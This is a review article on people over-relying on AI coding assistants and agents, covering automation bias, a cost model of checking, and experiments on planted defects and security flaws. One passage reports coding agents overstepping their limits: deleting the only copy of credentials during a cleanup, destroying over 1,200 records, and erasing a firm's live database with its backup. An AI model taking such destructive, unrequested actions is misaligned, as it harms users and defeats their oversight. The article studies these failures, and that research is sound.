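# Over-reliance on AI assistants in learning and coding: the evidence on when people stop checking

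## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Programmers and students learning to program now commonly use AI assistants to write and explain code. The output is right often enough that people accept much of it with little or no checking, including some that is wrong. Psychologists, software researchers and education researchers call this problem over-reliance, and they study when it happens, whether it changes with experience, and what might prevent it.

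Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded a typical case in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to build small functions with a coding agent, an AI tool that plans and makes changes to files by itself. One task was to merge overlapping class times in a timetable, room by room. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" (`<=`) where the task needed "less than" (`<`), so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 in the same room became one long class. The code ran and passed the checks that came with the task, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Testing two back-to-back classes would have revealed the error. One of the 12 people who received this faulty version fixed it. The group's average confidence that the solution met every requirement was 4.08 out of 5.

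Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong output when a feasible check would have revealed the error. Errors that the user could not feasibly have caught do not count. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a checklist with a similar limit to sort reports of AI incidents. The checklist excludes cases where a system erred but no one neglected to verify its output, and scams whose victims did not know that AI had produced the material.

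Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting output that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. That paper defines both mistakes by comparing the AI's performance with the person's, so someone over-relies when they trust the AI on something they would have done better themselves. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. For example, a beginner might accept flawed code that is still better than what they would have written. This is over-reliance if the test is whether a check would have exposed the flaw, but not if the test is who would have done better.

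Skipping a check can also be sensible. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and several described checking important work closely and accepting trivial work without checking it. This is reasonable as long as they judge the AI's reliability roughly correctly. Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual reliability warrants, which allows a good deal of work to go unchecked.

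### Errors of commission and omission

Two older terms from research on cockpits and control rooms describe tendencies that can lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for attention. A person can over-rely without either tendency, for instance because they cannot read the code.

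In *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA, the psychologist Skitka split the mistakes that result from over-reliance into two types. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it.

Her first experiment measured both. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could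 be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of these six directives.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events against 84, so relying on it helped on average even though it also led to new mistakes. They also underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at roughly 81 percent when the true figure was 94. People can evidently rely too much on a system at particular moments even when they underestimate its reliability.

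Both types of error occur in programming. Accepting the agent's `<=` in the timetable code is an error of commission. It is an error of omission to look no further because the supplied checks, which are the aid in this case, flagged no problem.

### What there is to check

As the tools have developed, people have had to judge more work at once. Code completion, the earliest widely used form, suggests the next piece of code at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues built Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time, for a first-year Java course (*To Tab or Not to Tab*, 2026). The student knows what the next line should do and can check the suggestion against that.

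A chat assistant gives the user a whole answer, perhaps a function with an explanation. The user can check it by running the code, looking up the documentation, or comparing the answer with the request. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure in such a conversation visible if the user notices and reacts, and invisible otherwise. One of its examples of an invisible failure is an assistant silently dropping one of several requirements, which a user can catch only by going back to the original request.

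A coding agent returns a large change, often across several files, that nobody watched it write. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Reading everything would cancel much of the time saved, so it is more practical to test the requirement most likely to fail or read the riskiest file closely. Which checks are feasible also depends on the user, and even these may be too difficult for people who build software purely by conversation, a practice known as vibe coding. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that such users may be unable to review the code themselves, and recommends secure default settings and automatic checks before anything goes public.

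Agents also take actions, and a permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it takes one. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), these prompts usually concern running a command, changing a file or accessing an outside resource. The user has to judge the action before seeing its effect. Practitioners in the study understood agents mainly through visible outputs, changes and logs, and were much less sure what the agents decided or did with data out of view. Many tools also offer an auto-approve setting, which lets the agent act without asking.

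People can often correct a wrong line of code later, but some actions are irreversible. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is casually asked to clean up a folder and deletes the only copy of a live system's credentials along with the rubbish. It also cites two real losses. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a firm called PocketOS, together with its backup.

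### Three meanings of experience

Researchers who ask whether checking declines with experience may mean any of three things by "experience." Exposure is how many outputs or prompts a person has handled in the current session. Tool tenure is how long or how often they have used AI tools. Subject expertise is what they know about the task itself, such as programming. A developer who has programmed for fifteen years but installed an agent this morning has high expertise and almost no tenure. Salerno and colleagues recorded the two separately among 115 practitioners. About 44 percent had worked in IT for more than ten years, but only 19 percent had used AI assistants for more than two.

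Dissanayake and colleagues measured all three in one experiment, with mixed results. Their main outcome was how often people fixed silent defects, meaning errors in code that passes the tests the user sees. The fix rate rose with self-rated Python expertise, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones, though only six people rated themselves beginners and seven advanced. Tenure, measured by how often people handed multi-step work to agents, made no detectable difference.

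Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, however, participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had scored. More exposure with feedback seems to differ from more exposure to apparent success, and a study that records only the number of tasks completed would not distinguish the two.

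### The measures and what they miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. Sixteen reported how often the final decision was correct, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. None of these figures shows whether people relied on the AI at the right moments. Thirteen of the experiments counted agreement with wrong advice, which is over-reliance in the usual sense. But that count includes people who were already wrong, received the same wrong answer from the AI, and kept their answer, even though the AI didn't influence it.

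A more careful method has people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two scores of this kind:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

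Twenty of the 22 experiments used some version of this sequence. It works for a quiz or a diagnosis but rather poorly for programming with an agent, because people ask an agent for code to avoid writing it themselves, so there is no first answer to compare. Research on coding therefore relies on cruder measures.

The easiest measure to collect is the acceptance rate, or for permission prompts the approval rate, which is the number accepted divided by the number shown. The acceptance rate depends on how edited suggestions are counted. Hutchison and colleagues analysed 55 students' work with Clover. On average, each student kept 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted about 18 more but edited them immediately, and ignored 36. Hutchison and colleagues treat edited suggestions as rejections, which puts acceptance at roughly 25 percent on these averages. Counting them as acceptances would give about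 50 percent. Neither rate takes into account which suggestions should have been accepted. Salerno and colleagues add that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so designers should not treat it as a settled preference.

Planting errors comes closer to the definition of over-reliance, because the researcher knows which output is wrong. Clover occasionally offered a line such as `count--`, which lowers a counter, where the student needed `count++`, which raises it. Students who pressed Tab more often accepted more of these lines (rank correlation 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). Part of that correlation is built in, because accepting the line counts as failing, so students pressing Tab at random would show the same pattern. Detection rates depend heavily on the error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, they ranged from 8 percent for the timetable to 75 percent for a billing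 task in which the agent's code ignored refunds. Planted errors are also usually more common than natural ones, and participants can become suspicious. One said that a poor first-round result made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

People can check for errors and still miss them, so Dissanayake and colleagues separately score checking activity, success, and how careful people believe they were. In their study, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but fixed only 28.

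Time spent is another common proxy for care. In the same experiment, people took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. The link is less clear between tasks, since people spent longer on the timetable than on the billing task (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but far fewer fixed it. Experts can also decide quickly because they recognise a bad suggestion immediately. Clover users who paused longer over suggestions accepted somewhat fewer planted errors, but their finished programs also passed slightly fewer tests. Both correlations were weak.

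Self-reports are easy to collect but often misleading. Participants missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People were more likely to have found the defect when they said they had checked more carefully than they usually did, while comparisons between people showed little. Questions about trust have the further problem that trust and dependence are different things. Slides from a 2021 event of the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describe trust as a subjective attitude and dependence as an objective behaviour, and say the correlation between them is often low. For example, Skitka's students underrated their aid but obeyed it anyway.

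Education researchers often measure over-reliance by testing students later without the AI. The scores show what students can do alone, which in a course may matter more than whether they got one exercise right, but they are an indirect measure of checking. A student can verify every line and still learn little, because checking an answer gives less practice than producing one, and a student who copied an exercise blindly may catch up by studying before the test. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a score alone whether a student checked the AI's work.

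### A thousand permission prompts

An invented example shows the weakness of approval rates. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, 10 of which would do serious damage. Users A and B each approve 970. User A refuses all 10 dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones, while User B refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all the dangerous ones. User C has switched on auto-approve.

| | Approval rate | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions |
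|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 97% | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 98% |
| User B | 97% | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 96% |
| User C | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |

A and B have the same approval rate but opposite records on the only requests that could do serious harm. Counting correct decisions is also misleading. It ranks C, who looked at nothing, above A, who caught every dangerous request, because dangerous requests are so rare that the harmless ones dominate any average. An approval rate proves that a user missed a danger only if it is above 99 percent. For example, a user who approves 995 of the 1,000 requests must have approved at least five dangerous ones. A lower rate could come from a user who was fully vigilant or from one who was not vigilant at all.

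The share of dangerous requests caught distinguishes A from B, but it must be read alongside the share of harmless requests refused, because a user could catch every dangerous request by refusing everything. Measuring both shares requires someone to establish independently which requests were dangerous, and it requires a lot of data. If 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous and the dangerous ones fall at random, a person who handles 50 prompts has about a 60 percent chance of meeting none, in which case their record contains no evidence about whether they would have caught one.

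## Why people stop checking: theory and a simple cost model

Decades before AI assistants existed, psychologists studied why people stop checking machines, mostly in industrial plants and aircraft. They mainly proposed that operators lose the skill to spot a fault or are paying attention to something else when it happens. A rival explanation from economics is that people choose to skip a check when it seems to take more effort than it is worth.

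### Operators who only watch

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined what happens when engineers automate an industrial process but keep a person to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The engineers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and make the process oscillate. They may then not know whether the strange readings come from the original fault or from their own correction.

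Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. Programmers who learned to code before assistants existed are in much the same position as those operators.

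Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has no good basis for choosing which decisions to reject.

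Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and industrial examples, and it fits some kinds of AI assistance better than others. A control-room operator has to keep up with a running process, whereas a programmer can stop, reread the code and run it again. The closest parallel is someone supervising an agent while it works. Her point about fading skill applies more widely. That is why she suggested that operators of the most successful automated systems, who rarely intervene, may need the most training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

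### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some people the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

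After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, which suggests that predictability can reduce attention even without high reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

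In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. For example, a pilot who is busy with the fuel may miss a fault that an automated aid did not report, and may also follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking the gauge. On their reading of the evidence, experts are susceptible as well as novices, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and working in a team does not remove automation bias.

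*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which 48 students flew the simulator alone and another 96 flew it in pairs, with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Pairs did no better or worse than individuals, though a second person might have doubled the chance that someone noticed a problem, or led each to leave the watching to the other. Across the whole experiment, the averages were 1.85 missed events out of six and 3.25 wrong directives followed out of six. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, to simulate their other duties, so the result is consistent with the attention account but leaves open whether a partner who only had to check would have helped.

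The same experiment tested instructions. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's directives, others that they must, and a third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The students who learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, against 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. Telling students that they must verify made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. None of these measures reduced omission errors. Because learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong directives students followed, Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias seems slightly too strong. Even so, the students who learned about the errors followed more than two in five of the wrong directives.

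### When a check is worth its cost

Skitka and colleagues themselves described automation bias as partly a matter of taking "the road of least cognitive effort". The economic account makes this precise by comparing the effort of a check with its expected benefit. Suppose that p is the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error passes, and c the cost of the check. Checking always costs c, but it prevents the loss only when there is an error and the check finds it. A person who wants to lose as little time as possible should therefore check when

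p × d × L > c, or equivalently when p > c / (d × L).

For example, suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through wastes 60 minutes. Checking saves time only if p exceeds 5 / (0.5 × 60), which is 1/6, or about 16.7 percent. The table shows one user's case as the tool improves, ignoring the time needed to repair an error once found.

| Chance of an error (p) | User's best choice | Outputs that pass with an error | Expected time lost per output |
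|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Check | 8.5% | 10.1 minutes |
| 16% | Don't check | 16% | 9.6 minutes |
| 8.5% | Don't check | 8.5% | 5.1 minutes |

When the tool's error rate falls from 17 to 16 percent, the user stops checking and nearly twice as many errors get through. The error rate would have to fall to 8.5 percent before as few errors got through as when the user was checking the 17 percent tool. The user still saves time at every step. The harm arises when someone else, such as a customer or the person who later maintains the code, bears part of the loss, because the user has no reason of their own to include that part in L. Among many users with different costs, the sudden jump in errors would become a gradual change, and total errors could rise or fall depending on how many users were near their threshold.

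The example also shows that over-reliance can occur under a sensible policy. At p = 16 percent, checking would have exposed 8 errors in every 100 outputs, so accepting those 8 counts as over-reliance. But checking all 100 outputs would have taken this user more time than it saved.

A larger loss lowers the threshold in proportion. If an error loses 10 hours instead of one, the same 5-minute check is worth making when more than 1 output in 60 is wrong. If it loses 100 hours, the threshold is 1 in 600. Reading a permission prompt might take only 15 seconds. If the action could lose 100 hours and reading reveals half of the dangerous requests, the threshold is 1 in 12,000. On this account, people should read almost every prompt that could destroy something valuable, if they can recognise a dangerous request. If they can't, d is close to zero and reading achieves almost nothing. When a 5-minute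 check guards against a one-hour loss and d is below 1/12, the check isn't worth making even if the output is certain to be wrong.

Checking may also help learners understand the material better. If g is the value of what they learn, in minutes of later work saved, they should check when p × d × L + g > c. If g is 2 minutes, the threshold in the example drops from 16.7 to 10 percent. If g is above 5 minutes, a learner should check every output, even from a tool that is never wrong. But checking takes time now and the benefit comes later, perhaps in an exam, so a student with a deadline tonight may treat g as zero.

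### Do people weigh the costs?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the cost account in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, and the researchers measured how often participants accepted the wrong ones. Participants received no feedback on their answers during the main phase.

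Making the AI's suggestions harder to check increased over-reliance. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Some participants also saw the AI's supposed route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50), where tracing a route unaided was laborious, but made no detectable difference in the easy ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they helped no more than the answer alone.

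People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last study, participants chose between a suggestion alone at full reward and a suggestion with an explanation at a lower reward. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written directions. People evidently valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

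These results support the general direction of the cost account but not its exact formula. Highlighting made no detectable difference in medium mazes, where some benefit would also be expected. The measure does not distinguish people who never checked from people who tried to solve a large maze, got lost and fell back on the AI's answer, so a harder maze may lower d as well as raise c. One version eliminated over-reliance by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw it, and the colour practically revealed the mistake. Real assistants' explanations rarely reveal their errors so clearly.

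Participants in the maze studies also saw one maze at a time and had no other task, much like the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well. The studies therefore show that costs influence people who are already attending to a decision, but they provide little evidence about someone answering email while an agent runs in another window. A programmer judging a single chat answer is more like the maze participants.

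Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how much checking programmers do when each check takes little effort. They recorded 21 programmers from one large organisation doing short tasks with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool. Each programmer then watched the recording and labelled what they were doing at each moment. Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4 percent of the session on average, more than any other activity, compared with 14 percent for writing new code.

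Each person saw about 49 suggestions in a session of about 12 minutes, so they spent an average of three to four seconds checking each one. If a check finds half of all errors and a missed error wastes five minutes, checking is worthwhile once just over 2 percent of suggestions are wrong. The large share of time spent checking is therefore what the cost model predicts. But Mozannar and colleagues planted no errors, so the figure does not show whether the checks worked, and the programmers knew that researchers were recording them.

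The programmers in this study also often accepted a suggestion first and checked it afterwards. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18 percent of those they verified first. One reason for waiting was that Copilot sometimes supplied a block of code line by line, and an early line might use a function that had not been written yet. Judging the finished block takes less effort than working out each line as it appears. In a log of acceptances, however, these programmers would look the same as people who never checked.

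### Misjudging the odds

The main weakness of the cost model is that people don't know p or d and often misjudge them. Skitka's students underrated their aid, so by their own estimate they had good reason to check its directives, and checking took only a glance at another part of the screen. They still followed most of the wrong directives. They also rated the task as no easier than students without the aid did, and did no better on the tracking task, so it is hard to see what effort they saved.

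The cost account could still hold if errors mattered little to these students, who were taking part for course credit. But a small enough L would explain almost any failure to check, so the account is testable only when researchers measure the costs separately or change them deliberately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

People who stop checking also lose their best source of information about p. They then notice only the errors that are obvious without checking, such as a program crash, so the tool seems more reliable than it is. People can also misjudge p by relying on the tool's average reliability. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time overall may be wrong far more often on unusual requests, and an experienced user who applies the average to an unusual request will skip a check that was worth making.

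People who misjudge d may keep checking and still be wrong about how safe they are. Suppose 20 percent of outputs contain errors and a user believes their checks find 90 percent of these errors, when they really find 30 percent. The user expects 2 percent of outputs to pass with an error, but 14 percent do. Something similar may have happened in the coding-agent experiment with silent defects, where most participants ran extra checks but fewer than half of the defects were fixed. Telling such people to check more would help little unless they also learned which checks can find the likely errors.

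Bainbridge argues that the ability to check depends on practice, so the threshold for checking can rise over time. If a programmer who rarely reads code any more finds only 30 percent of errors instead of 50, the threshold in the 5-minute example rises from 17 to 28 percent. Because each skipped check can make the next one less worthwhile, a person could end up checking very little through a series of choices that each seemed reasonable at the time.

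### What experience should change

The explanations lead to different expectations about exposure, tool tenure and subject expertise.

| | Fading skill | Divided attention | Weighing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Little effect within one session | Checking declines while the tool performs steadily and other work competes | Checking changes only if the user revises p, or if tiredness raises c |
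| Tool tenure | Checks become less effective if the user stops doing the work by hand | Practice with the tool does not cure the problem | Checking moves up or down towards what the user thinks the tool's record justifies |
| Subject expertise | Helps for as long as the expert stays in practice | Experts miss errors too | Experts check more, because their checks are quicker and find more |

A decline in checking during a session could therefore have at least two causes. If people have stopped paying attention, they should check more when their other work is removed, even if they learn nothing new about the tool. If they have concluded that the tool is reliable, removing other work should matter less, and raising the stakes or showing them an error should matter more. But other work can also make checking less worthwhile, because people have to look away from that work to check, so an experiment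 would have to vary attention and stakes separately to tell the explanations apart.

If beginners check more slowly than experts and find fewer errors, the model implies that they have the least immediate reason to check at the stage when they have the most to learn from it. Suppose an expert needs 2 minutes to check an output and finds 80 percent of errors, while a beginner needs 10 minutes and finds 20 percent. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes, the expert should check whenever p, the probability of an error, exceeds about 4 percent, and the beginner only when it exceeds about 83 percent.

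Mozannar and colleagues compared programmers by experience, but the groups were too small to support conclusions. Programmers who had used Copilot before accepted 38 percent of its suggestions, while first-time users accepted 29 percent. Those with longer professional experience accepted 30 percent, compared with 38 percent for the rest. Acceptance rates varied within each group by more than these differences, and someone who accepts more suggestions may still be checking all of them.

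## Experiments on finding errors in AI-written code

Whether a check is worth making depends partly on how often it finds an error, and researchers can measure that only if they know where the errors are. In an experiment, they can plant errors or set tasks with well-known pitfalls and inspect what people hand in. Several early experiments with AI assistants looked for security flaws, which are easy to miss because insecure code usually runs normally.

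### Security flaws in code that works

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to work on five short programming tasks. Thirty-three participants had an assistant built on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

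People with the assistant wrote secure answers less often on four of the five tasks. The rates with and without the assistant were 21 and 43 percent for encrypting text, 3 and 21 percent for signing a message, 12 and 29 percent for opening files only from one permitted folder, and 36 and 50 percent for adding a record to a database. Results were mixed on the fifth task, which used the language C. On the database task, 36 percent of the assisted group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with one person in the other group. In this attack, someone types database commands into an input field.

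On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those with the assistant and 2.0 for those without.

One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message and got code that was missing a line to load a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code after it passed them. The tests checked whether the code could sign a message, so they could not reveal that it was insecure. Reading the documentation might have revealed this, because the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. Since that check was feasible, accepting such code is over-reliance by the definition used here.

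The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In a group of 14, each person counts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the effect of the assistant fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056). About 85 percent of the participants were students. Comparing the groups also measures the effect of having an assistant, not of failing to check its output, and people without an assistant wrote plenty of insecure code too. More direct evidence on checking is that 87 percent of the secure answers in the assisted group differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. But people who know more about security may both edit more and write safer code.

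Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little harm from AI assistance. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, with or without code completions from a Codex model. The assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than the others. In the assisted group, 63 percent of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36 percent were in suggestions they accepted. We would need to know how much code came from each source to tell which was safer. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

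Both studies used models that are now obsolete. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Copilot, running on GPT-4o, with 44 professional developers. Each developer did one of two Java tasks with Copilot and the other without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get permission to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. With Copilot, developers produced more working code, but their use of the security features was not significantly safer. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. The researchers had told them that security would count, yet only two explicitly considered it in their requests to Copilot. When the researchers later tried requests aimed at security, Copilot avoided some but not all of the mistakes.

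Together, these results suggest that the assistant no longer made code less secure, but didn't make people better judges of security either. The studies differ in tasks, languages and participants as well as models, so the improvement may not be due to the model. An experiment by Asare and colleagues, as summarised by Mousavi and colleagues, found that Copilot improved security on a harder problem but not on a simpler one.

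*Insecure by design?*, a 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues from the University of Regensburg and other institutions, offers an explanation for the overconfidence. Developers often accept code once it runs and gives the expected result, and less experienced ones may not know what else to look for. Glas and colleagues think experienced developers are more aware of the risks but still tend to overestimate how well they can review AI code. They reviewed earlier work, including the study by Perry and colleagues, and ran no new experiment, so their paper is not independent evidence of overconfidence.

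*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with observed coding sessions for 15 professional engineers, and concluded that when engineers use AI assistants, their thinking about security appears to shift from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a database query by hand can prevent an injection flaw while typing it, but a query written by an assistant may already contain the flaw, which the programmer then has to find in review.

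### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors in the agent's code for the timetable task described at the start, so they could tell both whether people checked the code and whether a given check could have found an error.

The 36 participants each did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly faulty code for the third. The order varied between participants. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run a supplied set of checks, and could not move on until the code passed. Visibly faulty code failed these checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem, but code with a silent defect passed.

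Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 tasks with silent defects for which the researchers have usable results. The table lists each defect and a test that would have revealed it.

| Task | Silent defect | Revealing test | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge class times by room | Joins back-to-back classes | Two classes that meet at 10:00 | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
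| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag with and without capitals | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
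| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Each of these tests takes at most a line or two of input, and the hard part is thinking of it. The billing task explicitly mentioned refunds, so it was natural to try one. The timetable brief gave people less reason to wonder what happens when one class ends exactly when another begins, which may be why so few caught that error. Average confidence stayed within a narrow range, even though the share of defects people fixed varied ninefold.

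### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues used the recordings to trace how far each participant got towards finding the defect. Participants made an extra check in 65 tasks. In 40 of these, they examined a risk relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those 40 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 tasks and repaired the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check, at least one by reading the code.

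The 43 tasks in which the defect survived can be divided up by where the process stopped.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
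| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Defects therefore usually survived because people checked poorly, not because they didn't check. More than half of the surviving defects got past people who had rerun an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Some people also had the agent write the tests. That can work, but only if the user knows what the tests cover, and an agent that got a requirement wrong in the code may well repeat the mistake in the tests. Even a sensible test could miss the defect in the billing task. A cancelled charge is an obvious case to test, but the agent's code handled cancellations correctly and failed only on refunds.

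The last group in the table doesn't quite fit the definition of over-reliance, because those participants knew something was wrong. Excluding that group, people over-relied on the agent in 39 of 71 tasks.

These figures also give a rough value for d, the chance in the cost model that a check finds an error. Participants found the defect in 32 of the 65 tasks where they made any extra check, or about half. That average combines general checks, which almost never found the defect, with checks aimed at the right requirement, which usually did. Telling people to check more would mostly add general checks unless they also knew what to test.

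Deciding which checks were relevant took some interpretation, so the numbers at each stage are approximate. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first 75 percent of the time. Participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and about 43 percent when they missed it, which suggests that some of the most useful checking was careful reading that looked like inactivity in the recording. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measures of heart activity and breathing reliably separated successes from failures, so a tool would have had little basis for detecting inattention from them.

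Other observations also indicate that people rarely skip checking altogether in these settings. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared people programming with and without an AI model. Sixteen participants left the coding to the AI, and 11 of them then examined the code by hand to see whether it was good and followed the approach they had in mind. That result doesn't show how many errors they would have caught, and people who know that researchers are watching may check more than usual.

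### Confidence and expertise

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they had fixed the defect. They were highly confident in 79 percent of the tasks where it survived. Their average confidence was only slightly higher in tasks where they had fixed it, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 for the rest in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

A poor check can cause this kind of overconfidence. Someone who runs the supplied example, sees it work and asks the agent for reassurance has several pieces of evidence that seem to show the code is correct, but all of them would have looked the same whether or not the defect was there. One participant said that when the tests and the compulsory checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

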